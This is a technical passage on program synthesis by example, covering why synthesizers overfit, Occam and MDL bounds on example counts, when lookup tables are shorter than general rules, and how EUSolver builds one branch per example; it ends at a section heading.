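A deterministic learner always makes the same proposal after the same sequence, so it can propose at most *T*(*m*) programs. If the grammar can express more than *T*(*m*) functions, the learner never proposes some of them, and it fails when one of these is the target. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for SyGuS. The theorem does not imply that any single target is unlearnable, because a different learner could succeed on that target by proposing it first.

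With ten inputs and two possible outputs, there are 1,024 functions and *T*(2) = 381. If the grammar can express all the functions, every learner given at most two counterexamples misses at least 643 of them. *T*(3) is 6,141, which is more than 1,024, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner given three counterexamples misses any.

Padhi and colleagues also prove a version for infinitely many inputs, but it needs a grammar that can express uncountably many functions. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so no ordinary programming language meets this condition. The finite version can still apply when inputs have a fixed size, such as 64-bit integers.

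A second group of theorems concerns what they call the potential for overfitting, the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. There are

|*X*|! / (*m*! (|*X*| − *m*)!) × |*Y*|^*m*

possible sets of *m* examples. If a set singles out one function, no other function in the grammar fits it, so two functions can never share such a set. A grammar with more functions than there are sets must therefore contain a function that no *m* examples can single out. With ten inputs and two outputs, there are 960 sets of three examples, too few for 1,024 functions.

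The potential for overfitting also never falls when a grammar grows, because the larger grammar keeps every wrong candidate from the smaller one and may add more. But counting wrong candidates is a crude measure. In all six integer grammars, the count is infinite as soon as there is one wrong candidate, because joining that candidate to itself with "or" gives another. The count also ignores the order in which the learner tries candidates, which determines how many wrong ones use up a round.

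### Trying small grammars first

The first remedy, PLearn, runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution that any copy finds. For a problem posed with the Polyhedra grammar, it runs four copies, from Equalities to Polyhedra. Any solution in a smaller grammar is also valid in the full one.

All five tools failed less often with PLearn than without it. With PLearn, failures also tended to decrease as the grammar grew, whereas without it they first decreased and then increased. This is roughly as expected, since a run with six grammars includes the run with five. The drawback is the computation needed to run up to six copies of a tool.

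Hybrid enumeration gets a similar effect from a single search. It stores each expression under the smallest grammar that contains it, so it never builds the same expression twice and can reuse small expressions as parts of larger ones. It always searches next the combination of grammar and expression size with the lowest estimated number of expressions, which is *c*^*n* for size *n* in a grammar with *c* symbols. With one grammar of 10 symbols and another of 20, it searches size five in the smaller grammar (100,000 expressions) before size four in the larger one (160,000).

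In logarithms, this order compares values of *n* × log₂ *c*, roughly the number of bits needed to write *n* symbols from a list of *c*. Hybrid enumeration therefore turns the restriction into a preference. The search can still reach a program that needs division, but it tries many programs without division first.

Padhi and colleagues built hybrid enumeration into LoopInvGen. The median running time stayed within 4% of the original LoopInvGen's for every grammar, while PLearn used about 5.5 times as much total computing time with Peano. The version of LoopInvGen that won the invariant track of the 2018 SyGuS competition solved 115 of the track's problems in 2,191 seconds. With hybrid enumeration, LoopInvGen solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved.

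All these tests had an oracle that could reject wrong programs. Padhi and colleagues point out that their definition of overfitting does not apply to pure PBE, where every program consistent with the examples meets the specification. But they cite a PBE system that searched gradually larger languages and needed significantly fewer examples to find programs that worked on new data.

### General-purpose languages

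Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, treat the designer's choice of what to leave out of the language as a learning problem. They start from a set of tasks, each with training and test examples, and look for a grammar in which the smallest programs that fit the training examples also fit the test examples. The grammar can exclude a wrong program or make it longer than a right one. They prove that, for a certain class of base languages, an algorithm can always find such a grammar or establish that none exists. The guarantee covers only the tasks supplied, and a new task may need something that the grammar leaves out.

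Python users have many kinds of tasks, and for some, such as converting country names to currency codes, a lookup table is the correct program. A synthesizer that could not write tables would fail on these tasks no matter how many examples it had.

Removing constructs from Python one at a time would not get rid of lookup tables. The expression `7 * 0**abs(x - 3)` returns 7 when *x* is 3 and 0 for every other integer, so a sum of such terms is a lookup table without a conditional, an equality test or a dictionary. A general-purpose language can express every computable function, including any finite table with a default output, so a restriction that removed all tables would leave a language that was no longer general-purpose. A synthesizer for Python therefore has to leave memorizing programs in the language and rely on the assumption that they are longer than the program the user wants.

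## What does choosing a short program guarantee?

If a synthesizer returns a short program that fits enough examples, the program will probably be right on most other inputs too. This result from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, holds only under certain conditions. The proof involves counting the wrong programs and calculating the probability that one of them fits the examples by luck.

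### Counting the wrong programs

Suppose the examples are drawn independently at random from the inputs the user will later run the program on. A program's error is the probability that its output differs from the target's on such an input. If "take the first number" is wrong on 30% of rows in the year-extraction task, its error is 30%. It fits one random example with probability 0.7, and ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%.

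That makes any one wrong program unlikely to fit ten examples, but a synthesizer chooses from many programs. If a language contains 2^40 programs (about a trillion) and each is wrong on 30% of rows, about 31 billion will fit all ten examples on average. After 91 examples, the average falls below 0.01, so the chance that any remain is below 1%.

In general, let *H* be the set of programs the synthesizer could return. A program with error above *ε* fits *m* examples with probability at most (1−*ε*)^*m*. The probability that at least one such program fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most |*H*|(1−*ε*)^*m*. Because 1−*ε* is never more than e^(−*ε*), this is at most *δ* whenever

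*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1−*δ* that every consistent program in *H* has error at most *ε*. This bound holds for any target in *H* and any distribution of inputs. Kearns and Vazirani prove a version of it in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their 1994 textbook.

The bound can be expressed in terms of program length if programs are written in a binary code in which no program's code is the beginning of another's. At most 2^*k* programs have codes of *k* bits or fewer, so *k* ln 2 can replace ln |*H*|. For programs of up to 40 bits, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the bound is (27.7 + 4.6)/0.05, or 647 examples. Each further bit adds about 14 examples.

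By this measure, a larger language requires relatively few extra examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that making a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits. At an error of 5%, that means about 276 more examples.

They also give a form of the bound that doesn't need a length limit chosen in advance. It divides the allowed failure probability *δ* unequally, giving a program of *ℓ* bits the share *δ* × 2^(−*ℓ*). In a code of this kind the shares add up to at most *δ*, so with probability at least 1−*δ*, every consistent program satisfies

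error ≤ (*ℓ* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*.

After 647 examples, the error limit is 5% for a 40-bit program and 2.9% for a 20-bit one. The shortest consistent program is never longer than the target, so its error limit is no higher than the limit for the target's length.

With only a few examples, these guarantees rule out almost nothing. After ten examples, the union bound for 40-bit programs excludes only error rates above 96%. The bound cannot explain why Flash Fill often succeeds with one example, because that success depends on a ranking tuned to what users want. It is also compatible with Gulwani and Jain's experiment, in which a random program that fit the single example given was correct more often than the one with the fewest operators.

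### Occam solvers

Finding the shortest consistent program can take far too long. For some kinds of hypothesis, including finite automata, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. But Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a nearly shortest hypothesis is good enough.

Their theorem covers polynomial-time algorithms that always return a hypothesis that fits all *m* examples and is at most size(target)^*α* × *m*^*β* bits long, where *α* ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ *β* < 1. For any such algorithm, the number of examples needed for an error of at most *ε* with probability at least 1−*δ* grows only polynomially in the target's size, 1/*ε* and 1/*δ*. Learning theorists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

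Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, adapted the idea to programming by example. They call a synthesizer an Occam solver if there are constants *α* ≥ 1, 0 ≤ *β* < 1, *c* > 0 and *γ* > 0 such that, for every target and every set of *m* inputs,

size(output) ≤ *c* × size(target)^*α* × *m*^*β* × (ln(1/*δ*))^*γ*

with probability at least 1−*δ*, for every *δ* below one half. The last factor is there for solvers that make random choices and sometimes return a larger program.

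If a grammar has *N* rules and a program takes |*p*| rule applications to build, the program's size in bits is |*p*| times log₂ *N*, with the logarithm rounded up. A grammar with the variable *x*, the operator + and the constants 1 and 2 has four rules, so each application adds 2 bits. The program *x* + 1 takes three applications, so its size is 6 bits. If the grammar had the constants from 1 to 100 instead, the same program would be 21 bits.

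The condition that *β* is below 1 excludes programs that grow in step with the examples. Suppose the output has *S* × *m*^*β* bits, where *S* depends only on the target. Leaving out the confidence term, the bound requires *m* ≥ *S* × *m*^*β* × ln 2 / *ε*, which rearranges to

*m* ≥ (*S* ln 2 / *ε*)^(1/(1−*β*)).

With *S* = 40 and an error of 5%, this is 555 examples for *β* = 0, about 307,000 for *β* = 0.5 and more than 10^27 for *β* = 0.9. When *β* is 1, *m* cancels out of the inequality, so further examples don't help.

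A lookup table is the standard example of *β* = 1. If the inputs are 64-bit integers and the outputs are yes or no, a table takes 65 bits per example. Even one bit per example would be too many. The union bound would then be 2^*m* × (1−*ε*)^*m*, which is below 1 only if *ε* is more than one half, and random guessing already achieves an error rate of one half on yes-or-no outputs.

Ji and colleagues prove that a solver that always returns the smallest consistent program is an Occam solver. The target is consistent, so the smallest consistent program cannot be larger than the target, and the definition holds with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0. A solver that picks a consistent program uniformly at random is not an Occam solver. In a language that allows programs of up to 1,000 bits, most consistent programs are typically close to that limit, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length.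 The size of the program it picks therefore depends on the language rather than on the target.

The random solver also has a guarantee when the language is finite, because the finite-class bound covers every consistent program. But for programs of up to 1,000 bits, with the same error and confidence as before, the bound requires about 14,000 examples, compared with 647 for the smallest program when the target has 40 bits. Ji and colleagues chose Occam learning over the PAC criterion because, in a finite language, every solver that fits its examples meets the PAC criterion.

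The definition lets an Occam solver return a program larger than the smallest one, which is useful in practice. Ji and colleagues built an Occam solver, PolyGen, that solved about ten times as many of their benchmarks as the best available solver that always finds the smallest program.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof multiplies the probabilities of fitting each example, which is valid only if the examples are independent. Examples in a counterexample loop are not independent, but this matters little because the oracle also rejects wrong programs. A person who types the first two rows of a sorted spreadsheet doesn't choose examples at random either, and has no oracle to reject a wrong program.

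The inputs must also come from the distribution on which the program will run. The 5% error limit applies to that distribution as a whole, so a program can meet it and still fail on every input in a rare format. For example, if names with a middle initial make up 2% of the distribution, the program can be wrong on all of them. Gulwani and Jain's requirement that a script work perfectly on any new valid input is much stricter.

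Finally, the guarantee holds only if the designer fixes the code before seeing the data. Suppose a designer looks at 647 examples first and then invents a language in which a table of exactly those examples has a one-bit code. For a one-bit program, the formula gives an error of less than 1%, but the table may fail on every other input. The formula doesn't apply because different examples would have led the designer to give the one-bit code to a different table, and the union bound has to count every table that could have received it.

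### Scarcity and simplicity

The proof depends only on the number of programs in *H*, not on whether they are simple. Short programs are useful because there are few of them. Shalizi makes this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) with a deliberately absurd set of rules. He numbers all possible yes-or-no rules and, for *n* data points, allows only those whose number is *p*^(*p*^*p*) for some prime *p* up to *n*.

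For 200 data points, there are 46 such primes. The probability that any of these rules has an error above 5% and still fits all the data is at most 46 × 0.95^200, or about 0.2%. Yet most of the rules are enormous. The rule number for *p* = 7 already has nearly 700,000 digits. Shalizi adds that an equally sparse random set of rules would do just as well.

Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, supports the objection by proving a result similar to that of Blumer and colleagues for an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. He argues that if the original theorem were a reason to believe simple hypotheses, this one would be an equally good reason to believe complex ones.

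Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that a small set is useless unless it contains the target or something close to it. Probably none of Shalizi's 46 rules will fit, and a learner restricted to them would need to know something about the target to choose a better set. A learner that searches by length can start at zero bits and raise the limit until the set includes the target, whatever the target is. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also argue that there is often no well-defined set of most complex hypotheses, because the same function can have infinitely many, ever longer descriptions.

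In an update to his note, Shalizi doubts that this last criticism is fair. He thinks Herrmann's learners are well defined but depend on how the hypotheses are written down, as ordinary Occam learners do. For example, anyone who fixes Shalizi's own 46 rules in advance can number them with six bits each, which makes them short programs in that code. In the proof, being short in a code fixed beforehand is the same as belonging to a small set fixed beforehand.

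The reply gives a practical reason to search short programs first, but no reason to think they are more likely to be correct. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, and cite Pearl's 1978 remark that no "logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". A preference for short programs does no better than any other preference when averaged over all possible targets. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam’s Razor*, defends a limited role for simplicity. He argues that a simpler class of hypotheses is better for learning because it has better guarantees, but that these guarantees are relative to the class, so prior knowledge limits how simple the class can sensibly be.

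Board and Pitt proved a partial converse to the 1987 theorem in 1990. If a class is PAC learnable and closed under exception lists, then an Occam algorithm can also learn it. Closure under exception lists roughly means that adding a list of special cases to a hypothesis gives another hypothesis in the class. The size of the output in their construction depended on the required confidence, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) extended the result to outputs whose size does not. Learning and compression are closely linked in these classes, but the converse doesn't show that an Occam algorithm is better than another successful learner.

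Whether short programs tend to be right on real tasks is an empirical question. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch sampled decision trees consistent with data from many real domains and report evidence for preferring small ones. Their result supports a simplicity prior for decision trees on those data sets, but spreadsheet tasks may differ, as the year example shows.

If the guarantee depends on the number of candidates, it may be better to count the programs a synthesizer tries than all the programs in its language. Domingos, in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, proposes estimating a hypothesis's error from the search steps that led to it, and reports that two versions of this method made a rule learner significantly more accurate. For a synthesizer that tries at most a million programs in an order fixed beforehand, the finite-class bound requires 369 examples instead of 647.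 The same program can therefore have different guarantees depending on how the synthesizer found it, a consequence that Domingos accepts.

### Outside the training distribution

Yang and colleagues study what happens when a program is used on inputs that differ from those in training. In one of their examples, the target accepts strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four characters, of which only 01 and 0011 are correct. A program that lists these two strings fits all the training data and may be shorter than one that compares the two counts. This program has no error on the training distribution, but it rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

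Choosing the simplest program can select a spurious rule in the same way. Suppose that in every positive training example two marked points lie on opposite sides of a ring, and in every negative example they lie on separate rings. The rule "the points are connected" fits these examples and is simpler than the intended rule, "the points are exactly opposite each other". More examples of the same two kinds would not rule it out.

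Yang and colleagues tested a related failure on small neural networks that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. One network read the full record of the calculation so far, including finished subproblems, while the other read only the current subproblem. Both trained on calculations with full records of at most 595 tokens. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

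| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Reads full record | Reads current subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Reading the full record did not reduce accuracy within the training range, as expected from the bound. Beyond that range, accuracy soon fell to about the level of guessing a digit.

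The accompanying theorem links such failures to short descriptions. Suppose a rule that reads the full record fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the subproblem. Then the rule gets at least one training subproblem right in its original context but wrong in isolation. Otherwise, applying it to the subproblems alone would also fit the data, giving an equally short rule that reads only the subproblem and contradicting the assumption.

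The experiment is weaker evidence about short programs than the theorem is. Ordinary network training does not search for the shortest rule. The network that read the full record also had to handle longer inputs than any it had seen, which may account for part of the drop. The improvement came from restricting the information a rule could use, much as a DSL restricts the operations available to a program. To do this for a new task, a designer has to know which parts of the input the target depends on.

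## When is a lookup table shorter than the general rule?

A preference for short programs excludes a lookup table only if some shorter program also fits the examples. Because a table grows with the number of examples and a general rule does not, the table is shorter at first. The number of examples needed before the rule becomes shorter depends on the task.

### The crossover in bits

Under the size measure of Ji and colleagues, each use of a rule from a 128-rule grammar adds 7 bits to a program, so *x* + 1, which uses three rules, takes up 21 bits. A lookup table in this grammar is a chain of conditionals such as "if *x* = 3 then 4, else if *x* = 8 then 9, else 13". Each example except the last uses five rules, for the conditional, the equality test, the variable, the stored input and the stored output. The last example uses one rule, for its output, which the chain returns for every input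 it has not matched. A table of *n* examples therefore uses 5(*n* − 1) + 1 rules and takes up 35*n* − 28 bits. The table below compares this size with the sizes of *x* + 1 and a more complicated general program that uses 40 rules.

| Examples | Lookup table | *x* + 1 | 40-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 bits | 21 bits | 280 bits |
| 2 | 42 bits | 21 bits | 280 bits |
| 8 | 252 bits | 21 bits | 280 bits |
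| 9 | 287 bits | 21 bits | 280 bits |
| 100 | 3,472 bits | 21 bits | 280 bits |

With one example, the constant is a third of the length of *x* + 1. With two examples, *x* + 1 is half the length of the table. The table is shorter than the 40-step rule for up to eight examples, so a synthesizer that always returns the shortest consistent program can't return that rule from eight examples or fewer, however well the user chooses them.

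With nine or more examples, the table is no longer the shortest program that fits, but a spurious rule of less than 280 bits may still fit. The bound from learning theory requires about 4,000 random examples to ensure, with 99% confidence, that every consistent program of up to 280 bits has an error of at most 5%.

### What moves the crossover

Suppose the rule costs *R* bits, each grammar rule *b* bits, each stored input *i* bits and each stored output *o* bits. The table then costs (*n* − 1)(3*b* + *i* + *o*) + *o* bits, so it is shorter than the rule as long as

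*n* < 1 + (*R* − *o*) / (3*b* + *i* + *o*).

For the 40-step rule, the right-hand side is 8.8, so the table is shorter for up to eight examples. A longer rule raises this limit, and longer inputs or outputs lower it. The 128-rule grammar has a separate rule for each constant, but a language for text usually has to spell constants out character by character. If inputs and outputs are 20 characters long and each character takes 7 bits, a branch takes 301 bits and the limit falls to about 1.5. The table is then shorter than the 280-bit rule only when there is a single example.

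A table also gets longer when each input has several parts. One benchmark used by Ji and colleagues has three integer inputs and a target program that takes 30 grammar steps. A branch that tests all three inputs takes 13 steps, so a table made of such branches is shorter than the target only when there are three examples or fewer.

Repeated outputs keep a table shorter than the general rule for more examples, because the table can return the most common output by default and list only the other cases. Suppose 7 of 1,000 examples have the output 1 and the rest have 0. A table that lists the seven uses 36 grammar rules, or 252 bits, which is still shorter than the 40-step rule. A language with a shorter notation for tables, such as Python's dictionaries, has the same effect.

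### A rule with a list of exceptions

A program can also state a rule for most inputs and store the outputs of the rest. The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a way to compare such mixtures with pure rules and pure tables. In its simplest, two-part form, as described by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* is the one that minimizes

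*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis that minimizes *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*), where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. In programming by example, *H* is a program and *D* is the list of example outputs. If a program gets every output right, the second term is zero, so the principle selects the shortest of the consistent programs. If a program gets some outputs wrong, the second term is the number of bits needed to correct them. Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, also uses such sums.

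Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the sum as the length of a message. Two people have the same table of data, but one copy lacks the last column, which holds a yes or no for each row. The other person sends a rule for predicting the column, followed by a list of the rows where the rule is wrong. If *k* of the *n* rows are exceptions, and both people know that *k* is at most *b*, the list costs

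log₂(*b* + 1) + log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rows out of *n*. The first term pays for stating how many exceptions there are, and the second for stating which rows they are.

In their example, the column records whether each of 14 Saturday mornings suits some activity, and nine of them do. Describing the column as "no, with nine exceptions" takes 14.9 bits, while sending the 14 answers directly takes 14, so the description saves nothing. This kind of description does save bits when there is more data and a larger imbalance. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. By the same formula, "always 0, with 2,000 exceptions" takes about 7,200 bits, compared with 10,000 for sending the digits directly. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly just prints the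 whole sequence.

A program that stores an exception can be shorter than one that uses a better rule, as with leap years. Suppose the examples label every year from 1850 to 2050, and the 128-rule grammar contains the constants needed. "The year is divisible by 4" takes 5 grammar steps, or 35 bits, and is wrong only for 1900. The full rule tests divisibility by 400 if the year is a multiple of 100 and by 4 otherwise, which takes 12 steps, or 84 bits. Adding a branch for 1900 to the simple rule takes another 35 bits, for a total of 70, which is still shorter than the full rule. This program fits all 201 examples but is wrong for 2100. If the examples also included 2100, a second exception would bring the total to 105 bits, and the full rule would be shorter.

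The result depends on how many bits it takes to list an exception. Quinlan and Rivest's code needs only 31 bits to list the three exceptions among the years from 1801 to 2200, because it refers to rows that both people already have. The simple rule and its list then take 66 bits, still fewer than the full rule. Quinlan and Rivest warn that decision trees will be too large if the code for exceptions is inefficient, and too small if the code for trees is inefficient.

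### Examples that may be wrong

The label for 1900 is correct, so a program should reproduce it. If an odd example is a typing error, the user would prefer the program to ignore it. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, describe a synthesizer that can do this by choosing the program that minimizes

loss + *λ* × size.

The loss measures how far the program's outputs differ from the examples, and *λ* sets the penalty for a larger program. If the loss counts wrong examples, the program may grow by up to 1/*λ* steps to get one more example right. In the 128-rule grammar, a branch for one exception takes five steps. If *λ* is below 0.2, it is therefore worth storing every exception that no better rule explains, but above 0.2 it is better to leave them wrong.

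The synthesizer can also look for the simplest program that is wrong on at most *k* examples. Or it can require the program to be right on a chosen subset and allow errors elsewhere, which suits a user who has checked some of the rows.

Handa and Rinard tested the method on 16 text tasks with four to seven examples each. They deleted one character from each output, then restored outputs until the synthesizer found a program that reproduced all the original ones. The synthesizer chose the program with the lowest loss and used size only to break ties. The table shows the results for three ways of measuring loss.

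| Loss | Tasks solved with every output damaged | Undamaged outputs needed for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Allows one deleted character per output | 16 of 16 | – |
| Counts character edits | 8 of 16 | 2 or 3 |
| Counts wrong outputs | 0 of 16 | 1 to 4 |

The perfect score came from a loss function designed for this kind of damage. Someone who didn't know how the outputs were damaged would have to use a more general one. The language also helped, since its programs can only join constants and pieces of the input. If it had conditionals, a program could store each damaged output in its own branch, and this lookup table would have zero loss and rank above the intended program.

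A second test used *λ* to trade errors against size. It took phone-number tasks with 400 examples each, some of them repeated, and gave each output digit a 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 probability of being replaced by a random one. The loss was the number of wrong characters. The synthesizer found a correct program in every case, both with *λ* at 0.001 and with *λ* at 0.1. At the highest noise level, only about one in ten three-digit outputs would be unchanged, but the errors are random and no short program reproduces them. Handa and Rinard expect more difficulty when the errors follow a rule, as they would if a user made the same mistake in many rows.

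### When a recurrence becomes cheaper than a list

For integer sequences, a program can compute exactly when the general rule becomes shorter than the lookup table. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) reveals each sequence one term at a time and compares the length of a table of the terms so far with the length of the shortest recurrence that generates them. A recurrence computes each term from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each term is the sum of the previous two. The recurrences can use up to six earlier terms, and their coefficients can depend on the position in the sequence. Ganeshan finds the candidates with linear algebra, so the result doesn't depend on a search that might miss the shortest one.

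In the study's encoding, the Fibonacci recurrence takes 22 bits: 4 for its form, 12 for its three coefficients and 6 for the two starting terms, 0 and 1. Storing the first four terms takes 19 bits and storing the first five takes 25, so the recurrence is shorter from the fifth term on. The study's method accepts the recurrence only at the seventh term, because it requires two more equations than unknown coefficients to guard against chance fits.

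Ganeshan first tested 61 well-known sequences of 34 terms each. The method found a recurrence for all 46 that have one of the allowed kind and for none of the other 15. A formula that counts the recurrence's coefficients and starting terms, plus the two spare equations, predicted how many terms the method needed before adopting the recurrence. It was exact for 41 of the 46 and within one term for the rest. Every recurrence was already shorter than the list by the time the method had enough terms to adopt it.

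When Ganeshan replaced the starting term 1 with 10^12, the Fibonacci recurrence was still adopted at seven terms. Ganeshan attributes this to the recurrence having to store its own starting terms, which makes its length in bits grow along with the list's. But under the study's code, the new recurrence takes 98 bits and the first three terms take 167, so the recurrence becomes shorter than the list at three terms instead of five. It is still adopted only at seven because of the required minimum number of terms.

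The larger test used 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with up to 30 terms of each. For 2,780 of them, a recurrence fitted all 30 terms. For another 1,887, a recurrence fitted the beginning and was shorter than the list, but later terms contradicted it, despite the two spare equations, and no other allowed recurrence fitted all 30. So about 40% of the sequences for which a recurrence was ever shorter than the list had no recurrence that fitted all 30 terms.

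More terms rarely helped. When Ganeshan retested the 1,887 sequences using every term in the database, he found a recurrence for only 29. He found none for 1,698, even with at least 40 terms, and the remaining 160 had too few terms to decide. The 1,698 are 90% of the sequences that had already failed, and about 36% of all sequences that ever fit a recurrence on some prefix. The abstract incorrectly gives the 90% as a share of the larger group.

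A sequence that repeats 0101010 shows how the method can adopt a wrong rule first. After seven terms, it adopts the rule that 0 and 1 alternate. The eighth term is another 0, which breaks the rule, so the method goes back to storing the terms. At the seventeenth term, it finds the correct recurrence, which repeats every seven terms. The method chose the alternating rule as soon as it was available because it favors short descriptions, and that rule was shorter than both the list and the correct rule.

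The study is by one independent researcher, and its figures apply to one class of rules. The primes, for instance, have no recurrence of the allowed kind, so the method stores them as a list, although a few lines of Python can generate them. Some of the 1,698 sequences without a recurrence may have short programs too.

### Targets with no short rule

Some targets have no short rule in any general-purpose language. Two-letter country codes, for example, are set by convention. Taking the first two letters of the English name works for France (FR) and Italy (IT) but not for Austria (AT), Germany (DE) or Switzerland (CH), so a correct program has to store at least the exceptions. A program nearly as long as its examples is therefore not necessarily overfitted.

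A lookup table built from 50 countries contains no information about any other country's code. If the synthesizer adds "take the first two letters" as a default, the program will be right for some of the missing countries and wrong for others. But the list of countries is finite, so a user can supply every country's code, and the table is then correct on every input that matters.

A synthesizer can avoid most of the work of building a lookup table if the table already exists elsewhere. *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (Singh and Gulwani, 2012) adds lookups in the user's spreadsheet tables to a language for transforming text. A program in this language refers to a table instead of containing it, so the lookup is a short general rule that also works for rows not in the examples.

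Programs that memorize the examples are still possible in such a language. In one task from an Excel help forum, a shopkeeper wants to calculate prices from item names, and the output for "Stroller" includes its markup of 30%. The correct program looks up the markup for the item in the current row. Other programs that fit this example store "30" as a constant, always look up "Stroller", or always look up "Aspirator", which has the same markup. The second row is for a bib with a markup of 45%, which rules out all three wrong programs. Singh and Gulwani prefer smaller programs with fewer constants, and every task in their tests needed at most three examples.

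## Why do solvers that split by cases produce one branch per example?

A synthesizer that tries programs in order of length finds the shortest program consistent with the examples, but the number of programs to try grows exponentially with length. Many synthesizers therefore search for the parts of a program separately, an approach called synthesis through unification (STUN). A term solver looks for small expressions, called terms, that are each correct on some of the examples, until every example has a term that fits it. A unifier then looks for conditions that send each example to a fitting term, and combines the terms and conditions using if-then-else.

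For example, the program "if *x* ≤ *y* then *y* else *x*" has size 6, but its terms have size 1 and its condition has size 3, so a solver can find the parts much faster than the whole. But a constant that fits a single example is also a small term, and a program made of such constants is a lookup table.

### How EUSolver joins its terms

*Scaling Enumerative Program Synthesis via Divide and Conquer*, by Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa, describes EUSolver, one of the tools that Padhi and colleagues later tested. EUSolver lists terms in order of size and keeps a term unless an earlier one is right on exactly the same examples. Once the terms cover all the examples, it lists conditions by size and tries to build a decision tree, with a condition at each fork and a term at the end of each branch. If it can't build one, it adds another term and another condition and tries again.

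At each fork, EUSolver picks the condition with the highest information gain. Let *q*ₜ be the share of the examples in a set *S* that belong to term *t*. The entropy of the set is

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *q*ₜ log₂ *q*ₜ,

which is zero when one term accounts for every example. A condition splits *S* into *S*₁, where it is true, and *S*₂, where it is false. Its gain is the resulting drop in average entropy:

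*H*(*S*) − (|*S*₁|/|*S*|) *H*(*S*₁) − (|*S*₂|/|*S*|) *H*(*S*₂).

If several terms fit an example, EUSolver divides the example among them and gives more weight to terms that fit many examples.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the task is to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, given the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and their correct outputs, 1 and 0. EUSolver tries the constants 0 and 1 before the variables *x* and *y*. It then sets the variables aside because *x* is correct only on the example that 1 already covers, and *y* only on the example that 0 already covers. It proposes "if *x* ≤ *y* then 0 else 1", which has one branch per example, each returning that example's output as a constant.

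In this illustration, an oracle can reject the proposal with a counterexample such as (1, 2). EUSolver then replaces 0 with *y*, and after one more counterexample it replaces 1 with *x*. Without the oracle, the user would get the memorizing program.

### Small parts can make a large program

Ji and colleagues use a similar case to prove that EUSolver is not an Occam solver, meaning one that keeps its programs small relative to the target and the number of examples. In their case, the target is *x* + 1, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the only terms in the language are *x* + 1 and the constants from 2 to *n* + 1.

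For the input 5, the constant 6 gives the right output, and every other input has its own constant. The term solver tries all these constants before *x* + 1 because they are smaller. If the examples include all *n* inputs, each constant fits exactly one example, and the term solver keeps all *n* constants. Every example then has a term, so the term solver stops before it reaches *x* + 1. The unifier has to use every constant, so the program has *n* branches.

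Each grammar symbol takes *L* = log₂(*n* + 3) bits, rounded up. The target uses three symbols and takes 3*L* bits, while the constants alone take *nL* bits. For 100 inputs, that is 21 bits against 700, before adding any conditions. An Occam solver would need fixed numbers *c*, *α* and *β* < 1 such that, for every *n*,

*nL* ≤ *c* × (3*L*)^*α* × *n*^*β*.

Dividing both sides by *L* × *n*^*β* leaves *n*^(1−*β*) on the left and a power of *L* times a constant on the right. The left side grows as a power of *n*, while the right side grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n*, so the inequality fails once *n* is large enough. EUSolver keeps each term as small as possible but does not limit how many terms it uses.

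The proof assumes that EUSolver stops adding terms once the examples are covered, but in the pseudocode that Alur and colleagues published, it adds one more before it first tries to build a tree. In this tiny language the extra term would be *x* + 1, which fits every example. In a language with enough other terms between the constants and *x* + 1, the solver should again produce one branch per example. That result also depends on constants being short. If the grammar has only the constants 0 and 1, the solver has to write 6 as a long sum, and it reaches *x* + 1 first.

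A solver can likewise use many short conditions where one longer condition would do. In another task from the EUSolver paper, *x* and *y* are at least 0, and the program should return 1 when *x* + *y* ≤ 2 and 0 otherwise. EUSolver finds conditions on one variable first because they are shorter than *x* + *y* ≤ 2. It builds a tree that tests whether *x* is 0, 1 or 2 and sets a separate limit on *y* for each value, which takes six conditions. If the limit were 100 instead of 2, a tree of this kind would need 202. EUSolver can find the one-condition program if it keeps searching after its first solution. When it kept searching on 50 tasks from a programming contest, it found a shorter program for 18 of them.

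### Choosing conditions by information gain

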